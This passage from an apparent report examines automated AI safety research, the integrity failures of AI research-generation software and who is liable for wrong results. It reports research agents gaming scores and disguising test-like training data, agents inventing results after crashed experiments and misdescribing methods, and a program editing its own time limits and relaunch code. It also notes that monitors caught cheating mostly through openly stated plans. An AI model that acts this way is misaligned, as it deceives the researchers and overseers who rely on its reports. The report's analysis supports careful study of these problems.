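The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing tests already measure, including deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and leaking private information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to retrain a small open model so that it misbehaved less.

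An agent read the literature, wrote a short description of its method and submitted its code to a monitoring model, which rejected anything that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger AI. The agent could then train its model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests and sent back the scores. The agents never saw the test questions, so they could no longer use the trick of switching one answer at a time.

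The measure is again the share of a gap that a method closes, this time between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If a model answers honestly in 40% of cases and training raises this to 85%, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing percentage points, or 75%. The researchers combined the tests by multiplying the shares together and taking a root, so a method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

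According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained models on a further test that the agents had not been told about. For jailbreaks, this was StrongREJECT, which was built to avoid giving credit for useless answers. The methods also did better in almost every case in conversations generated by Petri, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score on the tests the agents had practised on.

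It is less clear whether the methods left the models' other abilities intact. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the full report is more cautious. On a test of following precise instructions, scores fell after the fixes for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These drops passed the check because the test had only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues describe the check as ruling out a collapse.

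They also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human proposals averaged 20%. That compares the best of many agent attempts with the average human proposal, and Anthropic describes the best agent method as only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also had one try each and couldn't see a score and improve, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea.

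Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases an agent only resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. Some agents tried to disguise training data that imitated a test. None of the cheating methods became a reported result. The monitor found these cases largely by reading the agents' reasoning, where they tended to state their plans openly, so a model that concealed its plans would be harder to catch.

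The final test was closer to real practice. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. The best of its 50 or so attempts used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

Wen and colleagues did not succeed on a production-grade model, and this apparent success came from a different set-up. Sonnet 5 developed its fix directly on the large model, so nothing had to carry over from a small one. Petri supplied both the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final result, and a model can improve on one set of staged conversations without improving as much elsewhere. The researchers also did not check whether the gain would survive the long further training that commercial models go through.

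### Questions with and without a score

Chen et al. and Kirgis et al. both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one study succeeded and the other ended in two rejections. The agents in the Anthropic study got a score after every half-hour of training and could try another method if it was low. The agents in the shadow evaluations got pages of written criticism, some important and some trivial. They had to decide for themselves whether to improve the paper or start again, and they did this badly.

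The studies also set different standards. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded if they beat an untrained model. They mostly refined known techniques, and 98% of the methods they proposed against flattery were versions of one published approach. A conference reviewer looking for original ideas might have rejected many of those as well. The agents were good at trying many reasonable things quickly, which is valuable when a reliable test can pick out the best one.

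Many of the hardest safety questions have no such test. Wen and colleagues could calculate the performance gap only because they had the correct answers and hid them from the models. Their experiment stands in for cases where people supervise a system that knows more than they do, and in those cases nobody has the answers. The researchers hope that a good general method found on problems with known answers will also work on problems without them, but methods transferred unevenly between tasks, which is a reason for doubt.

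A faulty test also produces misleading scores. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Faults on that scale distort the result when a person runs a benchmark once, and an agent that makes 150 attempts will tend to find methods that benefit from them. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers from each test by hand and by requiring progress on several tests at once. When they let agents work on only one test, the resulting method did not carry over to others.

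### The case for automating safety research

Anthropic argues that automating safety research is urgent because AI is starting to help build its successors. If AI speeds up work on making models more capable while safety research still depends on a limited number of people, safety will fall behind. Wen and colleagues add that their field has far more promising ideas than researchers to test them. Agents could take over the well-defined problems and free people for the vague ones. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers paid their human participants $150 an hour.

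The first premise is in dispute. Kirgis and colleagues mention that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol as having saved its staff weeks of work on training a smaller model, but left this out of the model's 81-page safety document. They read their own results as early evidence against full automation of AI research, but concede that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies needs open-ended research and how much comes from improving a known score, which agents already do well. The argument for urgency requires only that the second kind of work speed up.

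A more serious problem is that the same methods help capability research at least as much. Nothing in Chen and colleagues' loop is specific to safety, and someone who replaced the deception tests with mathematics tests could use it to look for better ways to teach models mathematics. Anthropic has published the code for both of its systems. Chen and colleagues expect capability to improve faster than alignment in some cases, because feedback on capability is easier to get, while the worst alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They also cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems where people can't reliably judge the answers, since wrong results would look like progress.

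The evidence supports assigning agents to work on failures that several good tests already measure, then checking the results on a test the agents have never seen. Even this would change what the field needs from people, as Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing tests that agents can work towards without gaming them. Much of this work would fall to open-source evaluation projects, and one of them, Inspect Evals, was already short of engineering time when most of its users were human.

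## How do wrong or copied results get through when nobody checks them?

People who use research-generation software may read only the finished paper, where a broken experiment can look the same as a sound one. Researchers who opened the files behind generated papers found numbers that no experiment had produced, methods that were not in the code, and references to papers that do not exist.

### Results with no experiment behind them

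Experiments often crash, but a program told to write a paper still has to fill in the results section. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether research agents stay honest under pressure, cites logs in which agents made up placeholder data after a failure and then reported the analysis as a success. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) puts the test's combined rate of failures and flawed output at 34.2% of 231 runs. The rate may well be lower in ordinary use, because the test's designers chose situations that tempt agents to cheat.

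FARS, a program from the company Analemma, gives a better idea of ordinary use. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that it ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers about AI, at roughly $1,120 each. Volunteer reviewers with access to the code and logs examined 140 of the papers and flagged integrity problems in 39 (28%). The flags were mostly on papers that were weak anyway, appearing in 43.5% of reviews that gave the lowest score and 2% of those that gave the highest score awarded.

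Audits for hidden faults in the methods of generated research are much more accurate when they include the files from the research process. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* summarises results from Luo and colleagues, whose audits were right 81.5% of the time with these files and 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing, with the manuscript alone.

A paper can also report a real number from the wrong experiment. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested five research programs, including one they had built at Google. Each program made three attempts at each of five computer systems problems, producing 75 papers. The researchers reran the submitted code to check whether it reproduced the score in the paper. Five of 12 papers by Sakana AI's The AI Scientist-v2 passed. In four of the seven failures, the model that wrote the paper had access to results from every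 round of the search and took its score from a different experiment. One of these papers reported 25.39 when its code scored 22.79, but another reported a score that was too low, so some of these errors probably came from confusion.

A score can be worthless even if rerunning the code reproduces it. One of the five problems was to arrange a table so that a language model could process it faster. A program called AI-Researcher moved values between columns within each row, which improved the score and ruined the data.

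### Methods that the code does not contain

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared reports with code for AutoSOTA, a program that tries to improve on published AI models. They set aside 92 of its 188 repositories, mostly because the data or trained models were missing. Of the other 96, 28 had at least one mismatch between the report and the code. In ten, the code did something substantially different from the method described. In seven, information from the test had leaked into training or tuning, which makes a method look better than it is.

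Rerunning the code doesn't reliably catch mismatches between the code and its description. Shen and colleagues could reproduce the reported numbers for 33 repositories, but eight of those did not match their descriptions. One report said that a new input to the model had cut its error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique, so a researcher who built on that explanation would be following the wrong idea.

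Meng and colleagues found the same fault in AutoResearchClaw, where only 3 of 15 papers matched their code. They traced it to the way the program divides its work. The agent that writes the paper receives information about the experiments but not the logic of the code, so it invents names and descriptions for the method. With Google's own program, 14 of 15 papers matched. The other paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code followed fixed rules and never called a model.

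### Invented and misused references

Whether a program invents references depends largely on where it gets them. Meng and colleagues found no real publication for 42 of the 201 references in papers by a program called DeepScientist, or for 21 of AI-Researcher's 222. Both programs let the model write references from memory. The AI Scientist-v2 takes them from a database of papers, and all 159 of its references were real.

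Three of AutoResearchClaw's 196 references were bad, all because of the same error. The program comes with a hand-made list of important papers, in which somebody had given a real 2013 paper the wrong title. The software adds that entry to papers on matching topics, so it appeared in all three papers on one problem. An error in shared software can spread further than one person's copying mistake, because it keeps going into users' papers until a maintainer fixes it.

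A cited paper can also exist and still not support the sentence that cites it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, mentions a finding from physics that agents working without extra guidance "cite but do not confront" the literature their claims depend on. Someone has to read the cited paper to catch this, because looking up its title only shows that it exists.

### Ideas without credit

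In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) examined whether the ideas in generated research were original. Earlier studies had experts rate how new an idea seemed, which works badly if the expert doesn't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts to presume that the documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. The experts judged that 12 of 50 research documents written by language models (24%) had either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed a large part of one, and the original papers' authors agreed. Including cases that the original authors had not confirmed, the share was 36%.

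The experts judged three of the sample's ten papers from The AI Scientist to be plagiarised. With so few papers, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The plagiarised documents did not credit their sources and got past the plagiarism checks built into the programs.

Sakana's team rejected the charge. It argued that many of the overlaps were with related work that the program had failed to cite, and that human authors routinely make such omissions. Part of the dispute is about how much similarity counts as plagiarism. Byeongjun Park, a researcher whose method an AI-generated manuscript closely resembled, did not think the two were similar enough.

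The study's design could have inflated the figure, because people told to presume plagiarism tend to find it, and the original authors have an interest in getting credit. But those authors also know their own methods best, and a step-by-step match is more than a missing citation, so 24% is a reasonable estimate for those documents. It may not hold for current models, because the ones tested are now old. Lu and colleagues, the team behind The AI Scientist, have since listed the reuse of other people's ideas without proper credit among the risks of automated papers.

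*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) concluded, from ratings by six experts in five fields, that programs that write research plans in several steps can be less prone to plagiarism than a single prompt. But the study did not compare the plans directly with published papers, so a copied idea that was new to the expert would have counted as original.

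Automatic checks have trouble catching copied ideas that have been reworded. Text-matching software finds nothing, and a keyword search fails if the model has given an old method a new name. An outside evaluation found that The AI Scientist's search had let through micro-batching, a standard technique for training models, as an original idea.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) compared several programs' originality checks with human judgement. For 45 generated ideas, a person had read 20 abstracts and decided whether any paper already did substantially the same thing. The check from the first AI Scientist rejected 11 of the 17 ideas judged not new, but also 11 of the 28 judged new. Two other checks rejected none of the ideas, and another rejected 44 of the 45. These are not typical error rates, because only one person judged each idea and the researchers had picked some ideas because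 other checks had rejected them. The results do suggest that passing a novelty check means little unless the reader knows which check was used.

Copying is unfair to the original author and can mislead readers about the evidence. If a generated paper presents an old method under a new name, readers may think two groups independently developed similar methods and found that they worked.

### The runs that a paper leaves out

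A paper can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by leaving out experiments that its author ran and discarded. Suppose a program runs twenty separate tests of a filter that is meant to block dangerous requests but does nothing. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless method appears to work 5% of the time by luck. The chance that all twenty tests correctly find no effect is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one makes the filter look effective. If the paper reports only that test, readers would have reason to think the risk of a false result was only 5%.

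Picking the best run also exaggerates the size of an effect. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of twenty runs of a method that has no effect will appear, on average, to improve the score by about 3.7 points.

A reader who knew about all twenty runs could correct for them by requiring the successful one to pass a 0.25% threshold, or by repeating it on new data. But programs often make far more than twenty attempts. With 150 attempts, about as many as the agents made on each problem in Anthropic's August study, the chance of at least one lucky success is over 99.9%.

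Most developers don't publish the records that would reveal discarded runs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed what outsiders can check and called the shortfall the "verification gap". Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the execution logs or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices, so others can repeat a run exactly). With the code alone, an outsider can run a new experiment but can't find out how many the developers ran. The same share, 38%, reported any method for checking that an idea was new, though the people classifying the systems agreed less often about this.

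Waks and Glocker (2026) explain in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* why a better reader would not solve this problem. If a folder of results lacks a file that the researchers had promised beforehand to produce, that is a serious fault. If they had made the file optional, nothing is wrong. The folder is identical in both cases, so even the best reader cannot tell which it is by studying the folder.

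Their remedy is a study contract. Before any experiment starts, a person approves a record of the question, the data, the methods to be compared, the measures of success, every planned run and the evidence each claim will need. The program may propose changes but can't approve them. Afterwards, a checker compares the contract with the record of what ran. If the contract lists 24 runs and only 20 succeed, the final record must account for the other four. Someone who saw only the 20 results might not notice anything odd. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

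Waks and Glocker tested this on eight pairs of small studies, each with a sound version and a version with a deliberate fault. They gave 18 AI judges the results without the contract. Nearly all the judges flagged faults that left a contradiction in the files, such as one method getting more computing time than another. Only one flagged a missing results file, and two flagged a missing statement of how the data had been divided. But none of the judges rated a faulty study as sound, and many gave an undecided verdict, which their instructions allowed. The automatic checker detected all eight faults, but it had both the contract and the exact rule for each fault, so the comparison was deliberately unequal.

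A contract doesn't work if the agent can alter the logs, and it can't stop somebody from running twenty private trials and then writing the contract to fit the lucky one. It must also leave room for research to change direction, so Waks and Glocker suggest agreeing in advance which changes the agent may make without asking.

### Running code that nobody has read

Research-generation software writes code and immediately runs it, usually before anyone has looked at it. Code that runs directly on the user's computer can do whatever the user can, including deleting files, reading passwords and spending money on AI services.

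When Sakana AI announced the first AI Scientist in 2024, it reported that in one run the program had edited its code so that the script relaunched itself endlessly. In another run, the experiments took too long, and the program tried to extend the time limit instead of making them faster. Sakana also warned that a program asked to create interesting new software could create a computer virus by accident, and it recommended sandboxing.

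A sandbox helps only if the program inside can't change the sandbox's limits. An agent can extend a time limit written in a file it can edit, but not one that the surrounding system enforces. FARS's agents request computing power from a separate platform, which shuts everything down when the job ends. FARS also scans each set of files for passwords and access keys before saving it to the project's history. This is a sensible precaution, because exposed credentials were found in the AutoSOTA repositories, though they were among the less common problems.

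Many research agents also need the internet to download data and call language models, so users can't cut them off from it. A badly configured connection can let an agent reach outside systems, as when Claude reached real companies during the hacking tests. A sandbox also doesn't protect the research itself. If an agent extends its own time limit inside a sandbox, the computer is unharmed, but the agent's method may have had more time than the methods it is competing with.

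### When the false result is about a safeguard

The FARS developers suggested nine starting topics, none of them specifically about AI safety, and let the program explore from there. Safety and alignment became the largest topic the program added, with 13 papers. If those papers were typical, three or four would have integrity problems.

Mistakes about safety are unusually hard to notice in use. If a paper falsely reports that a technique speeds up training, people who try it will soon find that it doesn't, but a filter that doesn't work looks the same as a working one until somebody attacks it. In the meantime, a company that trusts the filter might release a more capable model or drop another precaution. A false alarm is easier to catch because it usually prompts someone to look again.

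The studies described here contain no documented case of a company or government relying on a false result from research-generation software. That is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because none of the audits tracked who used the papers, and a misled company would have little reason to announce it.

The closest example of this is Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, in which only a second test showed that one of the agents' top methods made no detectable difference to a production model. If the researchers had stopped after the first test, they could have written an impressive paper on supervising AI without discovering this.

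### Human papers have the same faults

A defender of these programs can say that careless people do all of this too. Waks and Glocker agree that the faults are old. Researchers have long been known to invent a hypothesis after seeing the results, switch the outcome they measure and leave out failed experiments. Shen and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues audited only generated papers, so their results can't show that AI does worse than human researchers.

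A program can record every run automatically, which is an advantage over human researchers, whose abandoned experiments may survive only in memory. FARS's code, logs and failed projects were published along with its papers, which is more than most human researchers publish.

A person who writes a false paper has to spend weeks on it and risks their reputation, whereas FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours, and a user could publish the output without understanding any of it. Errors in shared software also repeat from paper to paper, as AutoResearchClaw's bad reference did, so agreement between papers from the same program is weak evidence. Even if generated papers are no worse on average, they need more checking before anyone relies on them, and the records needed for that checking are often easier to provide than they are for human-written papers.

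### Checks built into the software

Developers have responded with checks that run before the paper is finished. Sakana's newest program, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), makes the writing agent map each claim to its source. A separate agent then checks a read-only copy of the files for exaggerations and contradictions. The program also uses different data to choose a method and to test the final version, and it runs experiments in containers. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a checking agent whose tasks include reading each cited source to confirm that it supports the claim.

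Such checks can work well. Google's ScientistOne links each claim to evidence as it writes. All 12 of its scores were confirmed when Meng and colleagues reran the code, and none of its 337 references was invented. The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit, so ScientistOne was likely to do well on the audit's questions. But the other programs' failures were real, and people checked the flagged scores and references by hand.

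Checking by machine after publication is less reliable. Shen and colleagues' tool found 23 of the 28 repositories with mismatches but wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 clean ones. OpenAI's Codex, given the same task, found 19 and wrongly flagged 47. A person would still have to separate the real mismatches from the false alarms.

The larger limit is that these checks compare one part of a project with another, so a paper can pass by faithfully reporting the results of a badly designed experiment. Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, include the warning "Automated integrity ≠ scientific validation" in the summary diagram for their own program. AutoResearchClaw's number check passed the paper that reported zero bias for every method for this reason. FARS also compares numbers with its records, but reviewers still found integrity problems in more than a quarter of the papers they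 read.

A check also covers only the recorded links between claims and evidence. Kumar and colleagues built a system that withdraws a claim when the evidence behind it changes, for example after a researcher corrects a faulty dataset. In simulated projects with complete records, it caught every affected claim. When the team deleted 5% of the recorded links, 17.2% of the statements that should have been withdrawn stayed in the paper. Many claims need several pieces of evidence at once, and losing the record of one leaves the whole claim unprotected.

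Users can also delete a check that keeps rejecting their papers, just as they can delete TinyScientist's watermark. A reader with only the finished PDF cannot tell whether the checks ran.

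## Who is answerable when a tool or a generated result is wrong?

When a false result gets past the checks, several people may have some responsibility for it. Scientific responsibility is the duty to correct the record, for example by repairing a scorer or withdrawing a paper. Professional responsibility means an employer, a funder or a journal can punish someone. Legal responsibility means a court can make someone pay damages or a regulator can fine them. A person can have one without the others. A volunteer who makes a mistake in a scorer ought to help repair it, but nobody can sack them and it would be very hard to sue them.

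### Why an AI system can't be an author

Journals assign scientific responsibility through authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the text, approved the final version and agreed to be accountable for it, which includes making sure that any doubts about its accuracy are investigated. A language model can't be accountable for the text it writes. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. It said in 2023 that human authors are fully responsible for their manuscript, including the parts a tool produced.

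The rule ensures that someone's name is on the paper, but not that this person has checked it. Even before AI, senior doctors put their names on papers they had barely worked on, and the ICMJE's criteria are partly meant to prevent that. Generated papers make it easier to sign unchecked work, because the person signing may never have had to understand it.

Some developers are open about how little checking took place. Lange and colleagues write that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted a paper that Sakana's newest program helped to produce "after limited human edits and verification". This is more candid than most papers, but readers still can't tell which claims somebody verified.

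Checking a generated paper thoroughly can also cost far more than generating it. The Australian company Explore Science built an AI system that designed a psychology study, tested 288 people online and wrote three manuscripts from the results. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project took 17 hours of processing and cost $114 on average, excluding about $4,500 in payments to participants. The system wrote its analysis code in continuous sessions of more than eight hours, so someone vouching for the analysis could need days to read the code. The paper has seven human authors, who say the system raises important questions about who should get credit for such work. The same questions apply to who should be blamed when the work is wrong.

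Punishment depends mostly on who employs or funds the researcher. In federally funded US health research, misconduct means inventing data, falsifying it or plagiarising, whether deliberately or recklessly, but not through honest error. A 2024 revision to the rules defined recklessness as indifference to a known risk of such misconduct. Software that generates research is well known for inventing numbers, so a funded scientist who published its output unread would struggle to call the result an honest error. These rules don't cover a hobbyist with no employer or grant.

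### Who has to pay

American courts generally enforce the no-warranty clause in free software licences, and the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every state has adopted, allows its "as is" wording. Most courts also refuse to award damages for carelessness if the loss was purely financial. The clause gives developers less protection if the software injures someone who never accepted the licence. That person might sue under product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such a claim go ahead against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI.

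The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under it, a company can't use a contract or licence to escape liability to an injured person. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, as nonprofits usually do. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds an exempt component into a product it sells, an injured person can sue the company but not the component's author.

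Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of personal data files. A business that lost money because it relied on a wrong benchmark score has no claim under it.

A directive also needs a national law in each country before people can use it against companies. By June 2026 only Hungary had passed one, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government has said it will meet the deadline.

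Each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness. The European Commission proposed common rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, according to Micallef Grimaud's *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Britain, where Inspect comes from, is considering a change like the EU's. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October that software and AI systems should count as products. Its final report is due in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

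### Security duties and stewards

Most of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers of software and connected devices will have to build them securely and keep fixing security flaws, usually for at least five years. The reporting rules already apply. According to the European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are already using since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72.

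The second LiteLLM attack came about six weeks after this duty began. LiteLLM's owner also sells a commercial version, so it probably counts as a manufacturer if it has EU customers. The poisoned release looks like the kind of incident it would then have to report.

Free software that its makers don't monetise is outside the act. Under its preamble, a grant or a company's contributions don't make a project commercial, and the act doesn't apply to people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. A volunteer who sends a pull request to Inspect Evals therefore has no duties under the act. GitHub and PyPI don't become distributors merely by hosting the code.

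The act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that look after free software without selling it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an independent site's copy of the law, defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software "intended for commercial activities" and ensures its viability. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some incidents. Their reporting duty starts only in December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. Manufacturers that break the main rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, but the European Commission confirms that stewards can't be fined.

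It isn't obvious which AI safety projects have a steward in this sense. Meridian Labs is plausibly Petri's steward, because it is a nonprofit that has taken on the tool's development and AI companies use the tool in their work. However, the preamble's examples of commercial use involve software that companies build into what they sell, and a testing tool usually stays on the tester's own machines. The one developer behind Inspect MLflow can't be a steward, because an individual isn't a legal person in the act's sense.

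Promptfoo is harder to classify, since OpenAI owns both a commercial version and a free one. The English text suggests that a manufacturer can't be a steward of anything. The French text only bars a company from being both for the same product, and the two texts have equal legal force. In July 2026 the Commission issued guidance more lenient than either, which lets one company be the manufacturer of a paid edition and the steward of the free edition of the same software (Fermigier, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). But the guidance isn't legally binding (Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), so a court could disagree with it.

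None of this deals with wrong scores. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a scorer that rejects correct answers doesn't meet that definition. A steward could fulfil every duty in the act and still publish a test that gives every model the wrong score.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. It exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, along with their output, and most research and testing done before a system goes on the market. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the act also exempts AI systems under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, use a prohibited practice or fall under its transparency rules, which cover systems that talk to people or generate content.

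Most evaluation tools are ordinary code and wouldn't count as AI systems. Petri might, because AI models run its conversations and judge them, but it could probably rely on one of the exemptions. If a company builds an open-source tool into a high-risk system, the tool's makers don't have to supply the documentation that a commercial supplier would.

Research-generation software writes text, so the open-source exemption doesn't free it from the transparency rules, though its developers could argue that the research exemption does. Developers who restrict how people use their software may lose the open-source exemption altogether, because it is for licences that let users freely use, modify and share the software. A licence that bans certain uses, like the RAIL licences, probably doesn't qualify. A company that chose such a licence in order to be responsible could therefore have more legal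 duties than a company that chose the MIT licence.

The act imposes much stricter duties on developers of the largest models, even if they publish those models openly. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. They are responsible for testing properly even if someone else made the test.

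### A volunteer's scoring error

Suppose a volunteer writes the scorer for a test of whether models refuse to help with dangerous chemistry. The scorer counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "I can't help", even if the model then answers the question. An AI company hires a testing firm, which uses the scorer to test the company's new model on 1,000 requests. The model answers 300 of them, but the scorer counts 200 of those answers as refusals. The company's safety report gives a refusal rate of 90%, when the true rate is 70%.

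The volunteer who wrote the code should help correct the mistake once someone points it out. The maintainers who accepted it have more responsibility, because users trust a shared collection partly because of its reviews. They should publish a corrected version and list the versions that were wrong. But they can't contact everyone affected, since people can install a free package without giving their name. Security flaws are listed in public databases that other software checks automatically, but no widely used equivalent exists for wrong scores, so a firm that pinned the old version may never hear about the correction.

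The testing firm should have read some of the replies. The scorer counted 900 replies as refusals, 200 of them wrongly, so a random sample of ten of those 900 would have included at least one error about 92% of the time. The company is responsible for the claim in its own report. If it or the testing firm kept the replies, somebody can run the corrected scorer on them without using the model again. The company should then correct the report and reconsider the release if a result of 70% would have changed its decision. If nobody recorded the version of the test or kept the replies, the company can't find out whether the mistake affected it.

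Professional penalties would be mild. Nobody needs a licence to evaluate AI models, so a careless evaluator can't lose one as a company auditor can. The testing firm could lose a customer, and its staff answer to their employer. The maintainers could stop accepting the volunteer's code, though that would be a harsh response to an honest mistake.

The volunteer and the maintainers would be very unlikely to have to pay, because the licence excludes their liability and the EU directive exempts non-commercial free software. Even if the scorer had been sold, it would be hard to treat as a defective part of the model, because it only measures the model. The testing firm, however, has a contract with the company, which could sue it for careless work unless the contract limits such claims.

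The company has the most to lose. If someone used the model's answers to make a poison and injured a person in the EU, the victim could sue the company without proving that it had been careless. If the model was defective, the poisoner's part in the harm wouldn't reduce the company's liability. The company also couldn't easily blame the test. The directive lets a manufacturer off if the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect, whatever that manufacturer knew, but reading ten replies would probably have revealed this one.

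The victim would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that its answers caused the injury. The directive makes this easier. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove fully, a court can accept that a defect or its link to the injury is likely, though the company may try to rebut this. A court can also order the company to hand over evidence such as test logs, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses.

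The EU could also question whether a test whose output nobody read met the AI Act's standard. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, with penalties of up to $1 million for large developers. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The company could probably show good faith easily, but showing reasonableness would be harder if neither it nor its testers had read any replies.

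This seems a sensible way to divide the legal risk, because the company is better able than a volunteer to check the result and to pay for the harm. However, a hospital that lost money after choosing the model for its 90% refusal rate could rely only on its contract with the company, which may limit what it can recover. A researcher who used the figure in a study would have no contract and so nobody to claim from.

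### A paper its author never read

Suppose somebody runs research-generation software overnight and posts the resulting paper online under their own name without reading it. The paper reports that an open-source filter blocks 99% of jailbreaks, but the experiment crashed and the program made up the figure. A small company reads the abstract and adds the filter to its chatbot.

The person who posted the paper has the same duty as any other author and should withdraw it as soon as someone questions the figure. They will be little help in working out what went wrong, because they know no more about the experiment than a reader does. The software's developers aren't authors of the paper, but if their program invents figures whenever an experiment crashes, they should repair it and warn users, and whoever maintains it should list the failure among its known faults. The company should have tested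 the filter against attacks before relying on it. A few hundred known jailbreaks would have been enough to show that it didn't block 99% of them.

A university could investigate the person for misconduct if it employs them. They didn't invent the figure, so the case would depend on whether publishing it unread was reckless. For someone without an employer or funder, the worst likely penalty is a ban from the site, and they may be able to open another account.

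Legal claims over wrong results would usually fail because courts have been reluctant to treat wrong information as a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. In the United States, an appeals court reached a similar result in 1991 in a case brought by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. Under the new EU directive, information, including the mere source code of software, is still not a product.

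In some countries, people who give careless advice can be liable to those they advised, as a consultant can be to a client. Publishing a paper that anyone can download rarely creates that kind of relationship.

The AI Act might require the paper to be labelled as AI-generated. People who use AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The person in this example put their name on the paper without reviewing it, so they couldn't rely on that exception. But the duty doesn't cover private, non-professional use, and the research exemption may remove it for professional users, since that exemption extends to a research system's output.

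The company would be liable for injuries its chatbot caused, including any the filter should have prevented, because a manufacturer is responsible for the free components it builds into its product. The volunteers who wrote the filter would not be liable. If the company also sold the filter separately as a safety product, the filter's failure to block attacks would count as evidence of a defect, because the directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage does so.

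If the person used a false name, perhaps nobody could be made to correct the paper. The supplier of the language model that invented the figure usually disclaims responsibility for accuracy in its terms. Other researchers might spend months building on the filter, and they couldn't get compensation from anyone for the lost time. In the scoring case, the maintainers know the code and have a reputation to protect, so somebody will probably repair the test. The false paper has only an author who never read it, and it may stay online indefinitely unless the site that hosts it takes it down.

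## What review do research software and AI-written papers already get?

A faulty test or a false paper may have to get past a software journal, a preprint site, a conference or a forum before it reaches its users. Some of these have experts examine the code, and others mainly limit how much each person can submit. Most changed their rules between late 2025 and autumn 2026 because of AI.

### Software journals

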